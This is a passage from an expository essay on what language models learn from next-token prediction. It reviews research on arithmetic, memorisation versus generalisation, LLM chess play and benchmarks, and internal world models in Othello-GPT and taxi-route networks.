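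GPT-3's performance also varied between tasks. It answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test correctly but did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was weak at writing programs and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

### Adding numbers

Arithmetic is a useful test because there are too many sums to memorise once the numbers are long enough. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random problems of each kind, with worked examples in the prompt, and accepted only exact answers.

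| Digits in each number (at most) | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

The largest GPT-3 model got 29% of two-digit multiplications right. The next largest model in the series, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time.

The researchers then searched the training data for their three-digit addition and subtraction problems, written either with symbols, as in "+" and "=", or with words such as "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's mistakes also included failing to carry a 1, which is the kind of error that comes from calculating. The search would have missed sums set out in columns or tables, but there are a million possible pairs of numbers below 1,000, and the web is very unlikely to contain 80%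 of them. The perfect score on two-digit addition is weaker evidence, because a large model could have memorized all 10,000 of those sums.

GPT-3 hadn't learned the school method of adding column by column either. If it had, with the same chance of error in each column, its 80% score on three-digit sums would imply about 93% accuracy per column, and therefore scores of about 74% on four-digit sums and 69% on five-digit sums. It actually scored about 25% and 10%. The tokenizer may be part of the problem, because it splits long numbers into uneven pieces.

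These scores are out of date, since current chat models translate French fluently and routinely add five-digit numbers. Their success is poor evidence of what pretraining alone achieves, because they have also had post-training, often write out intermediate steps, and may have access to a calculator or a programming tool. Research still finds problems with long numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that exact accuracy on number problems collapses outside the range covered in training, although many of the individual digits are still correct. It partly attributes this to the training text, in which small integers, round numbers and dates are common and long numbers are rare.

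### Many narrow tasks at once?

All this may have a less impressive explanation. The Salesforce researchers explicitly trained one network on ten tasks. OpenAI may have trained one on thousands of tasks without counting them, because the text already contained examples of each. GPT-3 would then be a large collection of narrow skills, and how well it did a task would depend on how much people had already done that task online. The title of the GPT-2 paper, which describes language models as "multitask learners", partly supports this reading.

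The reading has considerable support in the case of translation. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) found more than 30 million translated pairs, in at least 44 languages, in the training data of PaLM, a Google model that translated well although nobody had deliberately given it translations to learn from. Smaller models trained without such bilingual text translated substantially worse, though the effect shrank as the models grew. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that models given translated pairs at the start of training learned to translate, then lost the ability completely after the pairs ran out. This shows that the skill needed continual practice, but it doesn't prove that the skill was narrow, because neural networks forget general skills too.

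Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked the same question about arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so the researchers used open models with publicly searchable training text. The largest was GPT-J, with 6 billion weights. They counted how often each number below 100 occurs in that text, then asked the models to add each of these numbers to the numbers from 1 to 50, or multiply them. Finally, they compared accuracy on the most frequent tenth of numbers with accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

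With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplications right on average, and the gap in accuracy between frequent and rare numbers was 78 percentage points. For addition, the average was 88% and the gap was 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points between multiplying by 24 and multiplying by 23, although the procedure is the same. But the model was nearly perfect at converting decades to years, which only takes adding a zero, and the gap there was very small.

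Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model which had learned to multiply would do about equally well on all these numbers. Their finding is evidence against GPT-J having learned a clean procedure, but it is weaker evidence that the model memorised sums. Frequent numbers tend to be small or round, and people also find those easier to multiply. A model could also have a sound procedure but represent less familiar numbers imprecisely.

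There is some evidence for that last possibility. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that the embeddings of number tokens follow wave-like patterns in a range of open models. A suitable probe (a small classifier trained to read a fact from a model's internal values) can recover the number from these patterns almost perfectly. Earlier probes missed this because they weren't built to look for waves. The remaining imprecision accounts for a large share of the models' mistakes in elementary arithmetic, and adjusting the embeddings to fit the pattern more closely reduced those mistakes. It isn't obvious why this adjustment would help a model that only looked up remembered sums.

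### Tracing answers back to documents

Frequency counts show which numbers appear in a model's training data, but not which documents the model learned from. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to find those documents for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

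The direct way to measure a document's influence on an answer is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so the researchers used an approximation called an influence function:

influence of document x ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L is the loss on the document, and f is the log-probability of the model's answer. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and H is the curvature of the overall training loss. If the document had counted slightly more in training, θ would have shifted in the direction −H⁻¹∇L. Multiplying that shift by ∇f gives the change in the answer's log-probability. Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents this way for every question.

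For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, this happened twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The sample did include documents with steps of the solution for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but they had little influence. The influential documents showed how to do that kind of problem. For every slope question, the larger model's top 100 included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas the influential documents for most factual questions were different for each question.

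This is the best evidence here against the idea that models only look up stored answers, but Ruis and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Their 2.5 billion tokens were a small sample of the training data and could have missed a few rare but decisive documents, although they give reasons to doubt this. They also chose kinds of problem that the models already got right at least 80% of the time.

The result doesn't rule out the deflationary reading, however. Training text that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to others, but mostly not the answers to arithmetic or equation problems. The models had generalised across numbers within a task, which a table of answers could not do, but a set of separately learned procedures would produce this pattern. Code is a possible exception, since it was unusually influential for all three kinds of problem.

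Other work also finds that the balance between memory and generalisation depends on the task. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) measured how closely models' output probabilities follow the frequency of related phrases in the training text. The link was strongest for factual questions, the only task where it grew stronger in larger models. In translation and reasoning, larger models produced more novel output. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) found possible signs of memorisation in mathematics. It tested models on word problems with the question deleted, and they still gave the expected answer 20–40% of the time (37% for GPT-4o). The researchers suspect that the models remembered very similar problems, because their reasoning matched what they had written for the complete versions. Some of these answers may be fair guesses, since the missing question is easy to infer from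 a story that gives a price and a quantity.

Training on text that contains no facts to remember tests more directly whether prediction teaches anything transferable. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained models only on sequences generated by simple algorithms, then on ordinary data. The models learned better from language, code and mathematics after this first stage. So predicting one kind of sequence can build something useful for predicting quite different ones, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models learn only a collection of separate tasks. The benefit isn't fully general, however. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that particular kinds of generated sequence strengthened particular algorithmic skills.

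## Chess: how well language models play, and why

A chess game is a harder test for a text predictor than a sum, because the model has to produce dozens of moves in a row and a single illegal one shows that it has lost track of the position. Memory alone is not enough, because there are about 10⁴⁷ possible positions (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025, *ChessArena*) and most games soon reach one that nobody has recorded.

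### How a game becomes text

Chess players record their games in a compact notation, usually stored in a format called PGN (Portable Game Notation). "Nf3" means that a knight moves to the square f3, "e4" that a pawn moves to e4, and "O-O" that the king castles, a special move with a rook. To make a language model play, a program gives the model the record of the game so far and reads the text the model adds as its move.

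The record doesn't show the board, however. In both of these openings it is Black's turn:

```
A.  1. e4 e5  2. Nf3 Nc6  3. Bb5
B.  1. e4 e5  2. Nf3 d6   3. Bb5+ Nc6  4. O-O
```

In both games, Black has a knight on c6 and White has a bishop on b5. In A, "Nd4" is legal, and people do play it. In B, it is illegal because Black's pawn has left d7 and only the knight stands between White's bishop and Black's king. Players may not expose their own king to attack. A good predictor gives "Nd4" a fair probability after A and almost none after B. To do so, it has to combine an earlier pawn move with the line along which the bishop attacks.

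In openings as common as these, a model could get this right from memory. In a new position it needs some way to work out where the relevant pieces stand. (Researchers have since recovered board positions from inside networks trained on chess and Othello records.)

### The model that could play

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues the text it receives instead of replying to messages. Slatton (2023), who had just reported that GPT-4 couldn't play chess, tried the new model and found that it could. It readily beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, at a reduced setting he put at 1700 Elo, and lost respectably at one he put at 2000. He estimated the model's own strength at about 1800, and it never attempted an illegal move.

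These numbers are Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from game results. If a player has rating R and the opponent R′, the player's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent therefore has an expected score of about 76%, and one rated 400 points above has about 91%. Slatton's figure is a rough estimate from a few games, but it would place the model above most people who play online.

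For *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) connected the same model to the chess site Lichess, where anyone could challenge it. His prompt was a game record whose heading named two world champions, Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, as the players. He played a few dozen games against it himself, in positions that had never occurred online, and the model still played well enough to beat him. It made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. Assuming 3,000 independent moves, the true rate of illegal moves is very probably below one in a thousand.

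The closest the model came to an illegal move shows how literally it was continuing a text. A colleague of Carlini's castled on the king's side, which is written "O-O". Carlini's program had left no space after the move, so the model continued it with the token "-O", changing it to "O-O-O", which means castling on the queen's side.

### Predicting a game and trying to win it

Nobody had trained the model to win, but Carlini guesses that most games posted online are good ones, so a likely move is usually a good move. A likely move can also be a bad one, and he tested this with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The best reply is to play sensibly, but the model brought out its own king, one of the worst replies available, presumably because people who face the Bongcloud often join in the joke. When another opponent marched his king up the board,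 the model copied him move for move, and he checkmated it on move nine.

Carlini also tested the model on puzzles from Lichess, in which a player must find the winning moves. It solved one rated 2600 and missed others that any beginner would solve. For each puzzle, he then used a program to construct a bizarre but legal game that leads to the same position. The model did about half as well after these games as after the real ones. For an ordinary chess program, the moves that led to a position make almost no difference.

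Carlini suggests two explanations. The strange moves may have made it likely that both players were weak, so a good predictor should expect more weak moves. Or the unfamiliar sequence may have disrupted the model's record of where the pieces were. He counted both illegal and poor moves as failures, so his result can't show which explanation is right. Counting them separately would help, because a model imitating weak players should still play legal moves.

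### Why chat models played so badly

GPT-4 was generally the more capable model, but it could not finish a game against Carlini without making a few illegal moves. It also lost badly to a program that looks only one move ahead, even though Slatton had given it detailed instructions, descriptions of the board and room to reason. A year later, the blogger Dynomight (2024) found the same contrast in *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*. Dynomight played 13 models against Stockfish's lowest setting, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than all the others.

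Dynomight proposed four explanations. Large base models may be able to play chess until instruction tuning destroys the ability. OpenAI may have trained this model on more chess games. The designs of the networks may differ in some relevant way. Or different types of training data may compete, so how well a model plays chess depends on what else it learned.

As stated, the first explanation has a problem, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is itself instruction-tuned. Dynomight's later experiments, which Willison (2024) summarises in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, also count against it. With the right prompts, the chat model GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which would have been impossible if post-training had destroyed the ability. The two changes that helped most were including three examples of game records with valid next moves and having the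 model repeat the whole game before giving its move.

Repeating the game may help because it turns the conversation back into a game record, the form in which chess appeared in the model's pretraining data. It also gives the model extra computing steps in which to track the pieces. People playing ChatGPT in 2023 had noticed a similar effect in a handful of games. When they pasted in the full record at every turn, its moves stayed legal for 20 to 30 moves, but in ordinary conversation it lost track of the game by about move 8 or move 14.

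In a more systematic test, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for moves in the same positions with and without the history of the game, and didn't tell it which moves were legal. It produced a legal move 68.4% of the time from the position alone, 70.2% with a plain list of earlier moves, and 75.4% with the history in PGN. The two lists contain the same information, so the gain from PGN over the plain list probably comes from the notation, which Liu and colleagues think is closer to the model's training text.

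Willison noticed that only OpenAI had so far produced a model with any talent for chess, and found a likely reason in the appendix of an OpenAI paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The appendix states that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, all between players rated 1800 or higher. A puzzle test from the same year fits this explanation. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), GPT-4o solved 50.1% of 1,000 puzzles and GPT-4 solved 19.5%, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 7.2% and gave an illegal move 46.4% of the time.

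OpenAI's statement is about GPT-4, so we can only infer that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on similar data. Chess records were also not enough by themselves, because GPT-4 was trained on them and still played badly in chat. The most likely explanation is that the records taught the models to play and the chat format made that ability hard to elicit. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this properly, because that would require comparing the same base model before and after chat training.

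The chess data is evidence for both narrow and general training. OpenAI did not need a special objective to get a competent chess player, because the same loss that trains a model on French also trained it on chess. But someone had deliberately selected good games for the training data, so the ability did not emerge just from reading the web.

### Reasoning models and the random mover

Many later tests left out the game record. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), the model plays each turn through a short dialogue in which it can request the current board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It never sees the earlier moves. The first opponent picks its moves at random.

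This should be easy, yet models without special training in reasoning won an average of 0.7% of their games. They lost 71.9% because they failed to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly giving invalid replies. GPT-4o followed the instructions perfectly but won only 3.3% of its games and drew 90%, mostly because the games went on close to the limit of 100 moves a side. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before answering, won 45.4% on average, and OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting won every game.

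Kolasani and colleagues then matched the best models against a chess engine (a program built only to play chess) at several strengths. On its low setting, o3 was rated 758 on a scale based on the site Chess.com, slightly above the average player there. In an early version of the test, the chat models Saplin tested had won no games against the opponent that moved at random. By September 2025, models such as GPT-5 could beat an average Chess.com player, as Saplin reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?*.

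Models still had difficulty keeping track of the board from moves alone. Liu and colleagues included a blindfold mode, in which the model receives the moves one at a time in a conversation and has to work out the position. The share of legal moves fell from 98.0% to 86.9% for o3 and from 82.5% to 44.6% for DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. When asked to write out the board, DeepSeek-R1 got 5 of 100 positions right. GPT-4.1's share of legal moves hardly changed, but the share of its moves that Stockfish ranked among the three best fell from 29.3% to 20.2%, and it often appeared to guess by moving whichever piece it had moved last. The older completion model had followed whole games without writing anything out, which supports the view that the format limited chat models as well as their grasp of chess did.

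### How strong the models are now

The highest ratings for general-purpose models come from *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, Princeton, October 2026). Each model received the current and earlier positions in a compact notation, had a high reasoning budget, and played four games against each of eight engines. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, on a scale anchored to Lichess. The median grandmaster's Lichess rating in blitz, a fast form of the game, is 2730. By the Elo formula, that grandmaster would score about 95% of the points against Gemini.

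With only 32 games, the usual formula gives a result near 2200 against these opponents a 95% margin of error of roughly 175 Elo points either way, or somewhat less if many games were drawn. The ranking of the two models is therefore uncertain, but both are clearly weaker than grandmasters. More games would have been expensive, since a single game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost over $15.

Other tests give very different numbers for the same models. In April 2026, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first on a leaderboard for reasoning models, with a rating of 1869, and a third benchmark has put it at only 1149. The results for o3 differ even more:

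| Test | Opponents | What the model receives | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues | Random mover and one engine, on a Chess.com scale | Board and legal moves on request, no history | o3 (low): 758 |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly other language models, in their own pool | Position and last ten moves | o3: 1948 |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Eight engines, on a Lichess scale | Current and earlier positions | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 2201 |

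The main reason is that Elo ratings have no natural zero. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player in a pool would change none of its predictions. In Liu and colleagues' pool, where new players start at 1500, even the player that picks moves at random is rated 1524. Maia-1100, a chess program about as strong as an average human player, is rated 2220 there and about 1600 on Lichess. According to the notes to the *LLM Chess* leaderboard, human players' Chess.com ratings can't be compared with ratings from FIDE, the international chess federation, either.

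Ratings also depend on test conditions, so no single rating on these lists can establish how well language models play. Some tests supply a list of legal moves, and Liu and colleagues found that most models couldn't play effectively without one. Tests also differ in how much reasoning they allow and how many illegal replies a model can give before it forfeits. A low rating may therefore reflect poor chess, an unfamiliar format or a few lapses that lost whole games.

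Doroshenko also lists a separate leaderboard for continuation. Its leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 1810, close to the top score of 1869 on the reasoning leaderboard. If the two leaderboards share a scale, the best result from continuing a game was nearly as good as the best from reasoning about one. But the leaders are different models, so this comparison doesn't measure how much reasoning adds for either of them.

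### Models that learn only chess

Networks trained only on chess help to show where the limits of general models come from. One of these networks, Maia-1100, is also a pure predictor. Its developers trained it to predict the moves of human players rated around 1100, yet its own rating on Lichess is about 1600. We would not expect this if imitation capped a model at the level of the people it imitates.

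Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, and the other 60% divide evenly among six different mistakes. A perfect predictor of their moves gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 10%. A program that always plays the most likely move will therefore play the best one, as if the players had voted, even though most of them miss it. Sampling from a language model at a low temperature has a similar effect, because it makes likely tokens even more likely.

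Voting removes only the mistakes that differ from player to player. If most weak players fall for the same trap, the predictor will make the same mistake. Strong players' errors may also be harder to average away, because their best moves depend on calculating many moves ahead. Bhaskar and colleagues rated a version of Maia for 2200-rated players at only 2037. The comparison with Maia-1100 is rough because the two ratings come from different scales. Liu and colleagues also describe Maia-1100 as searching ahead in addition to predicting moves, which would account for some of its advantage.

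Another way to get past human level is to train on better moves than humans play. Google DeepMind trained a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with 270 million weights to reproduce the judgements of the chess engine Stockfish. Stockfish reaches those judgements by searching through many possible continuations, while the network predicts them directly. According to Liu and colleagues, the network played at grandmaster level. That is far better than GPT-5.6 Sol plays, and the network is small enough to run on a laptop. A transformer can evidently play excellent chess, so general models must be weak at it largely because of what they were trained on.

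Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to Leela, a chess network with 240 million weights. The combined model, QUEEN, has about 4 billion weights and explains its moves in words. They first trained the connection on questions about the board, such as which pieces stand on a given file. They then fine-tuned QUEEN on several thousand positions that GPT-5.6 Sol had explained. At this stage QUEEN had a rating of 1782, lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

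QUEEN then went through seven rounds of self-improvement. In each round, it explained a position and the positions that would follow from three promising moves. A second language model merged these into a better explanation, Stockfish filtered out explanations that led to worse moves, and QUEEN trained on the rest. Its final rating was 2697, more than 600 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and close to the median grandmaster. QUEEN learned by predicting text throughout, but Stockfish was used to select that text.

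Most of this strength depends on Leela, the borrowed chess network. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced it with a written list of the pieces and stopped after the first fine-tuning, the model's rating dropped to 514, the same rating as a model that had lost all 32 of its games. On chess puzzles, the share of first moves that weren't mistakes fell from 73.9% to 9.7%.

QUEEN's explanations are also weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, gave them 2.76 out of 5 for using chess ideas correctly, compared with 3.30 for Gemini's and 3.61 for its own, although QUEEN was the strongest player of the three. The judge may be biased towards its own style, but it also rated Gemini's explanations above QUEEN's.

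### The objection from a tiny puzzle solver

Researchers have often taken success on chess puzzles as a sign that a language model understands the game. Tang (2026) challenges that inference in *Generalization or Memorization?* with KinGPT, a language model with just 25 million weights that can only solve puzzles. It reads a position as a string of characters and predicts the best move. Its main training set had 13.3 million puzzle positions, none of which Tang used in the tests.

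He compared KinGPT with ChessGPT, a 3-billion-weight model with further training on games, puzzles and writing about chess, using 300 puzzles where the goal is checkmate in one, two or three moves. The best version of KinGPT found the right move in 84.6% of positions, and ChessGPT in 27.9%. On a wider set of puzzles, KinGPT got the first move right 70.3% of the time, against 53.6% for C1-4B, a 4-billion-weight model trained to reason about chess. This second comparison is less exact because the two models attempted different random samples of puzzles.

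Tang concludes that the larger models' scores come mostly from pattern-matching. He has good evidence for a narrower claim, that a model can do well on these puzzles without knowing anything else about chess. Puzzles also leave out much of what makes the game hard. Every puzzle has a winning move, but most positions in a real game don't, and the player has to recognise when one appears. Bhaskar and colleagues' results support this, since C1-4B lost all 32 of its full games.

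It is less clear whether KinGPT itself only matches patterns. It had never seen the test positions, so it can't have memorized the answers. To find a forced mate in a new position, it must have learned regularities that hold across many boards. Tang doesn't say what more a model would have to do to count as understanding chess. KinGPT can't talk about chess or do anything except play it, so its range of tasks is narrow, but that doesn't show how the network finds its moves.

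One of his control experiments strengthens the charge. Tang trained another version of KinGPT to predict the best move, this time on 54,681 positions from games that Stockfish had played against weaker versions of itself. It found the right move in only 2.2% of the puzzle positions, and only 28.3% of its answers were legal. A model that had learned the rules should at least move legally in a puzzle. But this version had about 240 times fewer positions than the main version and went over them thousands of times, which encourages memorisation. The experiment shows that training on a small set of games works poorly, but a larger set might have worked.

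Small changes in wording also had odd effects. Tang told two general language models how many moves away the checkmate was, which ought to help. The share of legal answers rose from 5.5% to 20.0% for one model and fell from 19.3% to 3.1% for the other, although both had 3 billion weights and, according to Tang, the same training text. Neither could really play chess, so this is better evidence of their sensitivity to prompts than of what stronger models know.

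Tang's remedy is to pair a general model with a program that checks its moves. With the checker, RedPajama, one of the two models, found the right move in 21.2% of positions, up from 1.2%. But it had up to ten attempts, and the program listed the legal moves after a wrong answer. The lists in Tang's two printed examples contain 50 and 32 moves. If only one move wins, ten different moves chosen at random from such lists would include it 20% to 31% of the time. There is therefore little sign that the checker improved the model's chess, although it made the output legal.

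### Does learning chess help with anything else?

If chess exercised a general ability to reason, training a model on chess should improve its performance on other tasks. Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights that had been worse at chess than a player that picks moves at random. They first fine-tuned it on conversations about chess and on reasoning that language models had written during games in the researchers' arena. Then they applied reinforcement learning, with Stockfish scoring the moves. Its rating in games where it had a list of legal moves rose from 1335 to 1776. It still played poorly without the list, and Liu and colleagues suspect it was partly relying on memorisation.

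They then gave it six tests that have nothing to do with chess:

| Test | Before chess training | After |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 25.9 | 48.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 18.6 | 19.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 41.3 | 39.8 |
| CruxEval (predicting what code does) | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 85.2 | 83.6 |

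The gain on ZebraLogic is large. In these puzzles, the solver uses a list of clues to work out, for example, who lives in which of four houses. The trained model worked through the clues in order and checked its answer at the end. The other scores hardly changed or fell slightly. Liu and colleagues also describe improvements in coding and mathematics, but the mathematics gain is under one point on a 30-problem test, and coding improved only in some versions of the training.

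Their additional experiments suggest that chess itself may not be the cause. When they replaced the chess stage of reinforcement learning with mathematics but kept the earlier fine-tuning on chess, the ZebraLogic score still reached 42.4. With mathematics and no chess at any stage, it was 28.0. So most of the benefit depends on the fine-tuning stage, in which the model imitated long written reasoning, some of it probably from more capable models. The model may have learned to work step by step, which suits logic puzzles. Testing whether chess matters would require fine-tuning the same model on equally careful reasoning about a different subject.

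## Othello and planetary orbits: what sequence models learn about the source of their data

A chess record lists the moves but not the board positions, which determine what moves can come next. Many other sequences also have a hidden source, and researchers often call a network's internal version of that source a world model. To test whether next-token prediction produces one, they train small networks on sequences from a source they understand completely, such as a board game, a street map or the law of gravity. They can then compare what the networks learned with the actual source.

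### A board the network never saw

Othello is simpler than chess. Two players take turns putting discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. If a row reads black, white, white, empty, Black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so no single entry in the list of moves gives its current colour.

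Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and the input does not specify that C4 is next to B4. One version learned from about 112,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The random games contain no strategy, so the best a predictor can do is spread its probability over the legal moves.

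On new games, the network's top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% of the time after training on championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorizing whole games can't explain the low error rates. Othello has four possible first moves, and when the researchers removed every game that began with one of them from the training data, the error rate on ordinary test games was still only 0.02%.

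Li and colleagues then tested whether the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, represent the board. They trained probes to predict from the activations after each move whether a square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. A probe with one extra layer got 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 25% wrong when applied to an untrained network, so the probe's own computation alone does not explain the low error rate.

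A probe can find information that a network contains but never uses. To test for use, Li and colleagues changed the activations partway through the computation until the probe's reading of one square changed to a different colour, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. If the network uses this internal board to predict moves, its predictions should now fit the altered position. The researchers counted the legal moves in that position, took the same number of top predictions from the network, and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors, down from 2.59), which could not have appeared in the network's training data.

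### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because of the labels they were trained on. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This raised accuracy from 75% to 99.6%.

Othello-GPT codes each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. The same activation pattern therefore stands for black on one turn and white on the next, so a weighted sum meant to detect "black" is fitted to contradictory examples. The relative code suits the task because the rule for a legal move, stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", is the same for both players. The researchers could also edit the model's board much more simply, by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. One list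 changed a disc's owner and left 0.10 errors on average, and another made a disc disappear and left 0.02.

This history shows that a probe can miss information a network contains if the researcher looks for the wrong description of it. A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even a one-layer Othello network encodes the board in a form that a linear probe can read, but that only deeper networks use it to choose moves.

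Experiments on chess found similar results with data from real players. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a network to predict chess records one character at a time. Linear probes could recover the board position from the network's activations, and editing this internal board changed the network's play. The network had also learned to estimate the players' skill. Adding a "skill" direction to the activations raised the network's win rate by a factor of up to 2.6.

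A player's skill affects which legal moves they choose, so estimating it lowers the model's loss. The finding also supports one of Carlini's two explanations for his puzzle results by making it more plausible that strange opening moves led the model to predict weak play. A network trained on random Othello games would gain nothing from estimating skill, because the moves in those games don't depend on it.

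### How many boards are completely right

With an accuracy of 99.6% per square, the probe makes about 0.26 mistakes per 64-square board on average. If mistakes were independent, about 23% of boards would contain at least one (1 − 0.996⁶⁴), compared with two thirds at the earlier probe's 1.7% error rate. Real mistakes probably cluster on difficult positions, which would leave more boards fully correct. Some mistakes may also come from the probe rather than the network.

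Either way, high accuracy per square is weak evidence that a network represents the whole position. A very low rate of illegal moves is also weak evidence, because a player usually has several legal moves and the network's first choice only has to be one of them.

Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer at which all 64 squares were right and the first at which the full set of legal moves was right. If the network always worked out the moves from the board, the board should be right no later than the moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often right first, increasingly so towards the end. The researchers suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few empty squares remain, such as whether an empty square has certain discs around it. But edits to the internal board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, with only 0.112 errors on average, so the network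 seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Keyon Vafa and his collaborators have made the best-known case against reading too much into these results. Their first objection is that a model can predict legal moves without keeping track of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 will predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are almost never full.

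They propose two stricter tests. In the compression test, two different histories lead to the same state, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the histories lead to different states, and the model should recognise continuations that are possible after only one of them. These continuations can be many tokens long, so the tests can detect confusions that a check on the next token would miss.

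For their main experiment, they took the pick-up and drop-off points of real New York taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a sequence of the start, the destination and then directions such as "N" and "SW". They trained some networks on shortest routes, others on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and others on routes that wandered at random. All of them did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

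The stricter tests, shown in the last two columns, gave a different result. The researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one and counted how many of the resulting routes were still valid.

| Training routes | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction, recall (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
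| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much more accurate, so random errors alone did not explain the network's mistakes.

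Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games passed the compression and distinction tests and handled forced moves almost perfectly. The one trained on championship games failed at both. There were also far more random games, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit came from their variety. GPT-4 showed the same gap between performance and consistency in a small logic test. It solved every seating puzzle when the clues fixed where all three people sat. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each set, so its compression score was 0.21.

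### Where the taxi network goes wrong

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the network trained on random routes and concluded that its bad routes came mainly from incorrectly tracking its position on a good map, rather than from a bad map.

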